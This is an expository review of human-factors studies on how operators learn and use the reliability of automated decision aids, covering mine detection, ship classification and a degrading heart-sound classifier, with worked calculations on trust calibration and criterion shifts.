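Before each aided block, the experimenters told half the participants whether the setting was high or low, and that they should expect a false alarm on 24% or 12% of trials. Those figures are actually the rates for images without a mine, so they are twice the true rates across all trials. As printed, the script also pairs the high setting with detecting "fewer" mines, which is backwards. The experiment therefore tests rough and partly misleading disclosure, which may resemble what operators get in practice.

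Informed participants trusted the aid more, but trust did not differ detectably between the settings in either group. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) likewise found that the type of error made by augmented-reality markers affected performance strongly and trust less strongly. Operators may not notice that one kind of error is hurting their performance more than another.

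Uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid did. Their average criterion fell from 1.12 at the low setting to 1.01 at the high one. Among informed participants it barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09. Knocton and colleagues think the steadier criterion is better, because mines were equally common in both blocks. That seems right, since an operator who is 84% accurate alone, makes errors independent of the aid's, and combines the two sources perfectly should report a mine on about half the images at either setting.

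That ideal operator would also be right about 90% of the time. The real participants, informed and uninformed together, were right 81% of the time at the low setting and 82% at the high one, compared with 84% in their second block without the aid. Telling participants the false-alarm rate made them steadier and more trusting, but it did not significantly improve their sensitivity in detecting mines.

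Hollands says in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that participants who knew how a target detector was biased were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. Telling people about an aid's bias therefore does not always make them resist it.

### Acting on an alarm and standing down without one

An operator who ignored the mine-detection aid would also have kept a steady criterion. To see how someone uses an aid, experimenters need to look separately at cases where it raises an alarm and cases where it doesn't. In 2004, Joachim Meyer proposed the term "compliance" for acting as if there is a target when the aid raises an alarm, and "reliance", used in a narrower sense, for standing down when it doesn't.

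Operators' compliance with alarms should depend on the share of alarms that are right (the positive predictive value), and their willingness to stand down on the share of all-clears that are right (the negative predictive value). In the mine study, the higher setting lowered the positive predictive value from 87% to 79% and raised the negative predictive value from 80% to 88%. Operators should therefore have become a little more sceptical of the rectangles and a little more willing to move on from an unmarked image. They could not work this out from either the aid's 83% reliability or its false-alarm rate alone.

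Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, tested whether people's responses to warnings (compliance) are separate from their responses to all-clear cues (reliance). Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in a blurred grid of nine digits, shown for two seconds. In two of the four blocks, a red cue ("threat") or a green one ("no threat") appeared before each grid, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. The experimenters measured compliance as the shift in a student's criterion from the blocks without cues to the trials with a red cue. They measured reliance the same way, using trials with a green cue.

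Students' response to the green all-clear depended on the accuracy of the red alarm, but their response to red did not depend detectably on the accuracy of green. In two groups where green was right 90% of the time, students used it when red was right 95% of the time. When red was right only 75% of the time, the false alarms seemed to make them disregard green entirely.

One earlier explanation was that people notice false alarms more than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues doubt the simple version of this, because their students saw a cue on every trial and got feedback on both kinds of error. They suggest that people may still pay more attention to alarms, or that people fear misses more than false alarms and so stop accepting an aid's "no target" cues at the first sign that it is unreliable. The scoring didn't justify that fear, since students lost the same number of points for either error,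 but calling the target a "threat" may have encouraged it.

### Why operators shift too little

In all four conditions that Wiczorek and colleagues tested, students with cues did worse than they would have by ignoring the grid and copying the cue. With the better pair of aids, copying the cue would have been about 92% accurate. In their final block, students using those aids reached a sensitivity that corresponds to about 88% accuracy, assuming a neutral criterion. With the weaker pair, the figures were 81% for copying the cue and about 77% for the students.

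Calculating the best shift in the operator's criterion shows how this can happen. If targets and non-targets are equally common and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best shift after a red cue is the natural logarithm of the odds that the cue is right, divided by the operator's own d′. Suppose red cues are right 90% of the time, so the odds are 9 to 1, and the operator's d′ is 1.2, about what these students managed without cues. The best shift is then ln 9 / 1.2, or 1.83 standard deviations, which is very large.

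| Shift after a red cue | Wrong reds rejected | Right reds rejected | Accuracy on red trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Half the best shift | 38% | 6% | 88% |
| Three-quarters of it | 22% | 2% | 90.0% |
| The best shift | 11% | 0.8% | 90.4% |
| Accept every red | 0% | 0% | 90% |

In the first four rows, the operator is equally good at telling the two kinds of image apart. An operator who makes half the best shift catches more than three times as many wrong labels as the ideal operator, but scores lower because they reject too many right labels, which are nine times as common as wrong ones.

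Even an operator who makes perfect use of what they see is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the cue alone, so feedback does very little to move operators towards the best shift. An operator three-quarters of the way there would need to see hundreds of red cues to notice that going further helps. Going further would also feel negligent, because the best policy lets nearly nine out of ten false alarms through.

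This explains small shortfalls better than large ones, since stopping halfway adds about one error per 40 red trials. Operators may also overrate their own eyesight, as the students who turned down the better aid's coupons apparently did. Or they may understand the aid's accuracy but underweight high probabilities, as prospect theory describes.

### Threat estimates in a soldier's view

The US Army is developing headsets that would mark possible threats in a soldier's field of view. Gardony, Whitig and Okano simulated one in virtual reality with 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29 of them (*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, 2024). A figure walked towards the soldier along a street from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to decide from its camouflage whether it was friendly or an enemy. The experimenters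 made some figures harder to classify by blending the two sides' patterns.

In one block, the headset only drew a box around the figure. In the others, it also showed a continually updated estimate of the chance that the figure was an enemy, which became more accurate as the figure came closer. The estimate appeared as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. Research on how people read charts favours dots because viewers can count them.

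Neither display had much effect on how often soldiers were wrong. When the camouflage was most ambiguous, they were wrong 48% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They may have answered too soon for the estimate to help. The experimenters had added points and other game-like features to encourage speed, and soldiers answered in 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 in an earlier version. After three seconds, the figure they had to identify was still far away and the estimate was close to its least accurate.

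The dots and the bar did make soldiers less cautious about labelling distant figures in unblended camouflage as enemies. With the box alone, 18% of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" ones. This pattern fits soldiers calling someone an enemy only when they are fairly sure, a caution that Gardony and colleagues attribute to training to avoid friendly fire. With the dots, the figures were 33% and 37%, and the bar also removed the difference. For closer figures, soldiers stayed cautious with every display.

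Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the aid more when they can't see well. That would be sensible, but the result looks worse for the people being identified. The gap closed because more of the "enemy" answers were wrong, while "friendly" answers hardly improved. The estimates are imprecise, so the true increase in wrong "enemy" answers could be small, but nothing here suggests that the display helped soldiers tell friend from enemy.

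### A confidence figure for each case

An overall error rate, even one that stays accurate, is an average and doesn't show an operator which labels to reject, but a confidence figure for each case could. Suppose an aid is 80% accurate overall, but 95% accurate on half the cases and 65% on the rest, while the operator is 75% accurate on both halves. An operator who knows only the averages should accept every label, and will be right 80% of the time. With a confidence figure for each case, they can keep their own answers on the second half and be right 85% of the time.

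In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this with 72 online workers. The workers used facts such as a person's age, occupation and hours of work to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered first, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Some also received accurate figures for how many times out of ten the AI was right on similar people.

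Workers who weren't shown the AI's confidence figures switched to its answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Workers who saw the figures switched much more often when its confidence was above 80%. Their trust was better calibrated by the usual standard, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The reason is that the AI was unsure about the same people the workers found hard. The workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. On average, then, workers gained nothing by keeping their own answer when the AI was unsure. In the invented example above, the figures help only because the operator is more accurate than the aid on its weaker half. Zhang and colleagues tried to create such an advantage by telling some workers whether the person was married, which the AI didn't know, but this did not significantly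 change the workers' accuracy.

Stating a model's overall accuracy can look more successful. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deception with help from a model that was 87% accurate, while people alone were 51% accurate. Telling people the model's accuracy led them to accept more of its labels, including wrong ones, and to get more answers right. Their criterion for accepting labels had shifted, and because the model was so much better than they were, almost any shift towards accepting its labels would have improved their accuracy.

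### Correcting for how probabilities feel

Confidence figures are calibrated when they match actual frequencies, so that it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Many neural networks are overconfident, and engineers usually correct their figures after training. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibrating the figures changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, both before and after seeing the model's estimate of the chance that the borrower would repay.

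Calibration reduced the average gap between the model's figures and the actual frequencies from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 to under 1 for loans. But people's ratings followed the calibrated figures no more closely than they followed the original ones. Each person saw only 20 cases, too few to notice an error of that size, so they may well have treated both sets of figures the same way.

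Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the figures using prospect theory, the account of decisions under risk that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from the 1970s onwards. In this theory people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The weight they give to a stated probability *p* is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

where γ is 1 for someone who takes probabilities at face value and lower for someone who distorts them more. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. At that value 90% feels like 79%, and 10% feels like 17%. The correction runs the formula backwards, so that a forecast of 79% appears on the screen as roughly 90%.

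The same distortion would help explain why operators shift their criterion too little. If a red cue is right 90% of the time but feels only 79% reliable, the odds feel like 3.7 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the operator will shift the criterion only about 60% as far as would be best.

In both experiments, people's ratings followed the model significantly more closely with the corrected figures than with calibration alone, but their ratings of trust did not change. The correlation may have risen partly because the correction pushes figures towards 0% and 100%, and people respond more consistently to figures that differ more. Nizri and colleagues also showed one group similar figures paired with random outcomes, and that group followed the figures less. This shows that people noticed when forecasts were useless, but it doesn't rule out that the wider spread affected ratings when forecasts were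 good.

People can agree more closely with a model without making better decisions. Someone who would hate to get wet may sensibly cancel at a 30% chance of rain. The people judging rain also had no other evidence to weigh against the forecast. Nizri and colleagues do cite an earlier study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which an AI that overstated its confidence made people's final answers more accurate. But it rains on only 79% of the days when the screen shows 90%, so an operator who takes the exaggerated figure literally will give the aid too much weight when their own evidence points the other way.

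## Classifying ships: learning an aid's reliability from experience

Operators often have to work out an aid's reliability for themselves, because bad weather, a faulty sensor or an enemy's interference can change it without warning. Jack Hutchinson, Luke Strickland, Simon Farrell and Shayne Loft studied how people do this in a simulated ship-classification task. They asked people about the aid's reliability after every label, whereas most earlier researchers had asked only after many labels.

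### The task

Participants saw a map of the sea with small white circles representing vessels. They went through the same steps for each vessel:

1. They used written rules to classify the vessel as one of six types, such as a cargo ship.
2. They rated how likely their answer was to be right.
3. They saw the aid's label and accepted or rejected it.
4. They learned the correct type, and so whether they and the aid had been right.
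5. They moved a slider to show the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the aid's next label would be right.

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024), Strickland, Farrell and colleagues describe three experiments of this kind with 260 students. In the first, participants classified 120 vessels. For the first 40, the aid was 90% reliable for one group and 60% for the other, and after that it was 75% reliable for both. In the second, participants classified 160 vessels. One group's aid was 75% reliable throughout. For two other groups, the aid's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels, starting at 95% for one group and 55% for the other. In the third, also with 160 vessels, the aid was 90% reliable except for vessels 41 to 80, when its reliability dropped to 70%, 50% or 30%, depending on the group.

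The experimenters never announced a change in the aid's reliability. They gave a reliability figure only in the third experiment, where they told participants at the start that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past.

The aid's errors were unrelated to the vessels' features, so participants could not learn which kinds of vessel it got wrong. They could catch a wrong label only by classifying the vessel well themselves. Many real aids fail in more predictable ways. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, Carter, Loft and Visser (2024) used a periscope simulator whose aid was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. An operator who has learned this pattern can accept every label in clear weather and reject every label in fog, which together make up two-thirds of the labels.

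### Estimates and acceptance

Participants' estimates of the aid's reliability moved towards the true value, but they lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. They also rose or fell sharply depending on whether the latest label was right, which psychologists call a recency effect. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), participants gave lower estimates after a period of low reliability, even once the aid was reliable again.

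The slider may explain some of the shortfall, because it reset to 50% before every estimate. If participants tended to stop moving it too early, they would have underestimated a 90% reliable aid but judged a 55% reliable one about right.

Participants accepted more labels when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classification, which is roughly what they should do. But their estimates and acceptance rates diverged after they experienced low reliability. Some divergence is expected, because the acceptance rate counts labels that match the answer the operator had already given. Suppose an operator classifies 70% of vessels correctly and never changes an answer. If the operator's errors and the aid's are independent and spread evenly over the five wrong types, the operator and the aid will agree on 67% of vessels when the aid is 95% reliable, but on only 41% when it is 55%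 reliable. The acceptance rate falls by 26 points even though the operator ignores the aid.

Learning that an aid is reliable also doesn't ensure that people use it well. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. Their performance fell furthest below the best possible level when the aid was most reliable.

### Five accounts of learning

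Strickland and colleagues fitted several models to each participant's estimates to find out how people turn a series of right and wrong labels into a percentage. They excluded 20 participants who seemed not to be taking the estimates seriously.

In Bayesian averaging, a person assumes that the aid's reliability never changes, so every label counts equally. The person starts as if they had already seen *m* right labels and *n* wrong ones, and the estimate is

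(*m* + right labels) / (*m* + *n* + all labels)

This works well if reliability is constant. But suppose the aid is 95% reliable for 40 vessels and then 55% reliable for the next 40. Ignoring the small effect of *m* and *n*, the final estimate is 75%, which is 20 points too high.

Under the delta rule, a person corrects the previous estimate by a fixed fraction of the latest error in prediction:

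*r*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁ + α(*c*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁)

Here *r* is the estimate, *c* is 1 if the latest label was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The estimate is a weighted average in which older labels count for less. At a learning rate of 0.35, the latest label has a weight of 35%, the one before it 23%, and the one before that 15%.

Any single learning rate is a compromise between adjusting quickly when reliability changes and estimating it accurately when it is stable. After a change, someone with a rate of 0.03 takes about 23 vessels to get halfway to the new level, and still has 30% of the way to go after 40. Someone with a rate of 0.35 gets more than halfway in two vessels, but their estimate is about as noisy as an average of the last five labels. If the aid stays 75% reliable, that estimate is typically off by about 20 percentage points, compared with 5 at the slower rate.

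The two-speed delta rule, which Strickland and colleagues call "two-kernel", combines a slow estimate with a fast one. The person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the gap between them exceeds a threshold. A large gap suggests that the aid's reliability has recently changed.

In memory sampling, people recall particular experiences instead of keeping a running average. Strickland and colleagues tested three versions. In the first, a person bases their estimate of the aid's reliability on a single past label, usually a recent one. In the second, the person uses either the latest label or the average of all of them. In the third, the person recalls earlier times when the aid had the same run of successes and failures as it has just had, and expects what came next then to happen again.

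In change-point detection, a person keeps the same estimate of the aid's reliability until there is enough evidence against it, then considers whether the reliability has changed. If they decide that it has, they discard everything from before the change and start counting again. They may later decide that the change never happened. Their estimates therefore stay flat for long stretches and occasionally jump.

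### Two wrong labels in a row

Suppose an operator follows the two-speed rule with a starting estimate of 0.80, learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35, and a threshold of 0.31. These values are close to the averages for the group whose aid's reliability started at 90% and fell to 75%.

| Latest label | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Operator reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 |
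| Wrong | 0.776 | 0.520 | 0.256 | 0.776 |
| Wrong | 0.753 | 0.338 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Right | 0.760 | 0.570 | 0.190 | 0.760 |

The first error barely changes the reported estimate because the gap is still below the threshold. The second error lowers the estimate from 78% to 34%, and a single correct label then raises it to 76%.

Two consecutive labels will both be wrong about 20% of the time if the aid is 55% reliable, but only 4% of the time if it is 80% reliable, so the switch is a reasonable but crude way to notice that an aid has got worse. It can also cause under-reliance when the errors were due to chance. An operator who is 60% sure of their own answer, and whose estimate of the aid's reliability has fallen to 34%, will reject a label they would have accepted one vessel earlier. If the aid is still 80% reliable, it will be right in 73% of the disagreements in which one of them is right.

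### Which account fits best

Strickland and colleagues compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-speed delta rule did best in seven of the eight conditions. Memory sampling did best in the group whose aid started at 55% and then alternated, but mainly because of one participant with an unusual pattern of answers. Without that participant, the two-speed rule did best there too.

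The ordinary delta rule did fairly well, but no single learning rate could account for both the large effect of the latest label and the slow drift towards the aid's true reliability. A rate high enough to match the effect of the latest label made the estimates drift too quickly.

| Aid's reliability in each block | Slow rate | Fast rate | Threshold | Best fit: either delta rule | Best fit: no learning |
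|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 75% | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 57% | 21% |
| 60%, 75% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 52% | 30% |
| 95%, 55%, 95%, 55% | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 48% | 7% |
| 55%, 95%, 55%, 95% | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 39% | 17% |
| 75% throughout | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 35% | 13% |
| 90%, 30%, 90% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 39% | 4% |
| 90%, 50%, 90% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 61% | 26% |
| 90%, 70%, 90% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 26% | 47% |

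The rates and thresholds in the table are averages over all participants in a group. The percentages cover only the 83% of participants for whom one model clearly fit best.

These individual results make it hard to identify a typical operator. Change-point detection best described between 4% and 37% of participants, depending on the condition. The memory-sampling models together best described up to 43%, and Bayesian averaging no more than 9%.

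Nearly half of the participants whose aid's reliability dropped only to 70% were best described by a fixed estimate. Some may not have been trying, but ignoring the drop would have made their estimates only slightly less accurate. Someone who kept answering 90% would have been off by 20 percentage points for a quarter of the vessels and right for the rest.

### Whether recency is a mistake

Participants in these experiments lowered their estimates after an error, which they should not have done unless they suspected a wider change. The experimenters had fixed the number of right labels in each set of eight or ten vessels, so a wrong label made the next one slightly more likely to be right. In a set of ten with seven right labels, for example, the second label has a 78% chance of being right if the first was wrong and a 67% chance if the first was right.

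Outside the laboratory, an aid's failures often cluster, because the fog or jamming that caused one error is still there for the next case. When they do, it makes sense for an operator to give recent labels more weight. Strickland and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack on an aid that has long worked well. An operator who weighted all past labels equally would take far too long to notice the change.

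Slow learning may also explain some of the lasting doubt that Hutchinson and colleagues found, even if people don't give the earlier errors extra weight. Suppose someone follows the ordinary delta rule with a learning rate of 0.04, and their estimate of the aid's reliability is 90% when its actual reliability drops to 30%. After 40 vessels, their estimate will average about 42%. If the aid then returns to 90%, their estimate will average about 81% after another 40 vessels and 88% after 80.

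### Why trust falls faster than it rises

Studies often find that people lose trust in an aid easily and regain it slowly. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured this in 75 adults who were asked which of two pictures they had seen before. Participants chose a picture, saw the suggestion of an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and made a final choice. After learning whether their final choice was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. On average, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points and right advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9, depending on the participant's own answers.

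Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more strongly than successes, but the delta rule predicts a difference like this without any special sensitivity to failure. If someone estimates that an aid is right 80% of the time, a wrong label lowers the estimate by 0.8α and a right label raises it by 0.2α, where α is the learning rate, so the fall is four times as large. When an aid is right four times for every error, trust in it can stay level only if each error lowers trust four times as much as each success raises it.

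Participants' trust in the aid fell more when they abandoned a right answer to follow its wrong advice (5.0 points) than when they kept their answer (3.7). Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Another possible explanation is that people follow advice when their trust is high, so they have more trust to lose.

Correct advice raised trust more when participants had first chosen the wrong picture (1.9 points) than when they had already chosen the right one (1.2). This difference seems fairly reasonable, because an aid that is right when the operator is wrong is more useful than one that is right only on cases the operator finds easy. Yang and colleagues, however, regard it as a bias too.

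### Noticing a drop of 5 or 10 points

The aid's reliability fell by 15 to 60 points in the ship experiments, but an aid can also get slightly worse. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalyse an experiment on such small declines that three of them had published earlier that year. Sixty people used an aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. In each of 12 scenarios, they first saw at least 60 cases to learn the aid's reliability, which was either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 cases, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 points lower. Participants pressed a button marked "Failure" when they thought the aid had got worse.

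The original analysis found that people reported larger drops earlier and more accurately. With the 90% aid they were slower but more accurate. The reanalysis estimates how likely a participant was to have pressed the button by a given point. After 100 cases, its fitted curves imply these figures for a typical participant:

| Drop in reliability | Aid began at 75% | Aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
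| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues focus on the size of drop that people have a 50% chance of reporting. After 100 cases, this threshold was 2.5 points for the 75% aid and 4.6 points for the 90% aid. The researchers suggest that people who start with a very reliable aid tend to dismiss its early errors as chance.

That threshold reflects both sensitivity and criterion. Participants had a low threshold with the 75% aid partly because they pressed the button readily, including 31% of the time when nothing had changed. The figures in the table give a d′ for a five-point drop of about 1.0 with the 75% aid and 1.5 with the 90% aid. Participants were better at detecting a decline in the more reliable aid, but they also wanted more evidence before reporting one.

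The difference in sensitivity makes sense because five extra errors in 100 are easier to notice when the usual number is 10 than when it is 25. If errors occur at random, an aid that is still 90% reliable will make 15 or more errors in about 7% of runs of 100 cases, while one that is still 75% reliable will make 30 or more in about 15%. Someone who knew the starting reliability exactly and counted every error would have a d′ of about 1.5 for the 90% aid and 1.1 for the 75% aid. The typical participant's d′ was close to these values, so inattention was probably not the main reason people missed five-point drops.

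Participants set very different criteria for reporting a failure. When the 90% aid had not changed, someone one standard deviation readier than average to report a failure would do so 39% of the time, compared with about 1% for someone one standard deviation less ready than average.

People tend to judge a machine's reliability too early when they can choose how long to watch it. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. The arm chose the right bin 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Once a student felt they knew how reliable it was, its reliability rose or fell by 25 or 50 percentage points, or stayed the same. Students reported when they noticed a change, and again when they felt confident about the new level. They made these judgements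 before they had enough evidence to be confident. Even ten objects provide little evidence, because an arm that is right half the time will sort seven or more of them correctly 17% of the time.

### Without feedback

Participants in the ship experiments always found out whether the aid had been right. Yang and colleagues told people only whether their own final answer was right, but with two pictures, people could work out from this whether the aid was right. With six types of ship, this isn't always possible. An operator who rejects the aid's label and learns only that their own answer was wrong can't tell whether the aid was right, so what they learn about the aid depends on what they chose.

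Without feedback, an operator never learns the value of *c* and so cannot apply the delta rule. Physicians were in this position when they used a heart-sound classifier that got steadily worse. The operator can still notice how often the aid agrees with them. For the operator who classifies 70% of vessels correctly, agreement falls from 67% to 41% as the aid's reliability falls from 95% to 55%. But if this operator treats their own answers as the truth, they will think the 95% reliable aid is only 67% reliable. Agreement will also fall if the vessels get harder to classify and the operator's accuracy drops, even if the aid's reliability hasn't changed. Agreement is even less informative with only two classes, where it falls from 68% to 52% for the same decline in the aid's reliability.

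An obvious failure can substitute for feedback, though perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked the work of AI agents, some of which contained defects that were not obvious. Participants dealt with 12 of 24 such defects when they immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people were in the group with the intervening task, so this is weak evidence that vigilance fades so fast. The result resembles the two-speed example, where one correct label was enough to restore the operator's estimate. Participants stayed highly confident even when they missed a defect, so doubt would not have prompted them to check again.

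## Physicians and a heart-sound classifier that fails in stages

A physician who accepts a classifier's label may not learn for months, if ever, whether it was right, whereas participants in the ship experiments found out after every vessel. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice an aid breaking down without such feedback. They also tested whether cognitive forcing, here answering before seeing the label, protects physicians from the aid's errors.

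### Forty heart sounds

The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Murmurs counted as abnormal, but irregular rhythms did not. A screen showed the patient's age group and sex, the point on the chest where the sound came from, and separate plots of the sound's waveform and frequencies. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked.

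The experimenters told participants that the aid had been 96% accurate in validation, correctly classifying 97% of abnormal hearts and 89% of normal ones. Those figures are consistent only if roughly seven in eight of the validation recordings were abnormal. In the experiment, half the recordings were abnormal, so an aid with those rates would have been about 93% accurate. But the experimenters had set the aid's labels by hand so that it became less accurate with each block of ten recordings.

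| Block | Aid's reliability | Normal hearts labelled abnormal | Abnormal hearts labelled normal | "Abnormal" labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 |

The mix of labels hardly changed, so participants could notice the classifier's decline only by comparing the labels with what they heard. In the last block, the experimenters also took the sound and the pictures from different recordings, which gave participants another clue. An aid that is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one to anyone who realises it, since they can reverse every label.

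Half the participants saw the label before they heard the recording. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the label and answered again. Their first answers provide the unassisted baseline. Everyone rated their trust in the aid after every fifth recording.

### How many wrong labels they accepted

Participants' accuracy with the aid fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have scored 90% by accepting every label. In the other three blocks, they did better than the aid but worse than participants did unassisted. Unassisted accuracy did not change detectably from block to block.

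Every label in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the 58% accuracy is also the rate at which participants rejected the labels. They accepted the other 42%. That acceptance rate is in line with an older study of mammograms by Alberdi and colleagues. According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced physicians in that study failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of incorrect advice.

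The aid did not cause all of those acceptances, because a physician who misses a murmur will agree with a wrong "normal" label anyway. Suppose the participants who answered before seeing the label were right 75% of the time. In 100 cases from the last block, 25 of their first answers would already have matched the wrong label. Their final accuracy was 52%, so they would have abandoned about 23 of their 75 right answers after seeing the label.

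The last block had no right labels, so the rate at which participants rejected right labels has to be estimated from the first block, which had nine right labels and one wrong one. Participants were 81% accurate in that block, so they rejected between 10% and 21% of the right labels, depending on how many of them caught the wrong one. In the last block they rejected 58% of the wrong labels, so they did distinguish wrong labels from right ones, with a d′ between 1.0 and 1.5. A physician who is right 75% of the time and ignores the aid rejects 75% of wrong labels and 25% of right ones, for a d′ of 1.35. On this rough comparison across blocks, the aid made participants more willing to accept both right and wrong labels, with no clear change in how well they told them apart.

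Few participants realised that the aid had become less reliable, even though it had just been wrong ten times in a row. Six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the experimenters asked whether the system had changed.

Schlicker and colleagues call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 22 reported no professional experience. Accounting for experience did not change the results. Unassisted accuracy stayed steady, so tiredness or a harder set of recordings is unlikely to explain the drop in assisted accuracy. The design alone could not rule out either explanation, because all participants went through the blocks in the same order and heard the same ten recordings within each block.

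It also suggests that the mismatched pictures did not make the last block much harder. However, nobody can tell how often participants rejected labels there because the labels sounded wrong and how often because the pictures did not match the sound. If the mismatch made some participants suspicious, a total failure without it would have misled them even more often.

### Why physicians doubted themselves

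Participants who answered first became less confident in their unassisted answers over the experiment, although those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to question their own judgement instead of the aid.

At first, that would have been reasonable. If a physician is right 75% of the time and believes that the aid is right 96% of the time, they should expect the aid to be right in 89% of their disagreements, provided that the two make errors independently. A physician who never learns the true diagnosis should therefore assume that a disagreement probably means they are wrong.

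The number of disagreements should eventually have changed this physician's mind. They would expect to disagree with a 96% reliable aid on about 2.7 recordings in ten. With the actual aid, they would disagree on an average of 3 in the first block, then 4.5, 5 and 7.5. Poor hearing could explain the first three figures, since someone who guesses will disagree with any aid half the time on average, but it can't easily explain the last. Ten recordings are a small sample, though, and a guesser would disagree on eight or more of them about once in 18 attempts. The best evidence that the aid had failed came in the last block, after two blocks in which the physician had good reason to blame their own hearing.

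Schlicker and colleagues report that confidence declined faster than trust, because the drop in initial confidence was statistically significant by the third block and the drop in trust by the fourth. This is weak evidence of a difference in speed, since participants gave only two trust ratings per block and these varied far more from person to person than the confidence ratings did, which probably made a drop in trust harder to detect. Confidence in the final answer fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. The study also had no group whose aid stayed reliable, so confidence might have fallen over the 40 recordings anyway.

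Participants' trust ended close to "neutral", which was surprisingly high for an aid that was by then always wrong. They still trusted it enough, or had little enough confidence in their own judgment, to defer to it in many disagreements.

Cardiologists say they would overrule an aid fairly readily. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Frings, 2026) reports a survey that asked 61 UK consultants how confident they would need to be in their own diagnosis to disregard an AI that contradicted it. The average was 69% if they had found coronary artery disease and the AI had not, and 65% in the reverse case. If they could only accept or reject, those thresholds would suit an aid that is right about two-thirds of the time but would be much too low for one that is right 96% of the time.

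Cardiologists who had more confidence in AI set a higher threshold, at least when they, rather than the AI, had found disease. This is appropriate because a better aid deserves more deference. But the question was hypothetical, and when asked what they would do about a disagreement, cardiologists most often said they would order more tests, which participants in the heart-sound experiment could not do.

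### Does answering first help?

Schlicker and colleagues expected cognitive forcing to help participants reject wrong labels. But in the last block, participants who answered before seeing the label were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the label first. The difference between the groups varied significantly across blocks, but their accuracy over the whole experiment was about the same. The 12.5-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is weak evidence that forcing does harm and better evidence that forcing brought no large benefit in that block.

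Earlier results had looked more promising. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. Buçinca and colleagues count all three as cognitive forcing, and found no significant differences between them.

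Participants followed wrong suggestions 48% of the time with forcing, compared with 64% without it. But they had about ten ingredients to choose from, and they found the right one in only 27% of these cases with forcing and 8% without it. People who had no AI found the right one in 49%.

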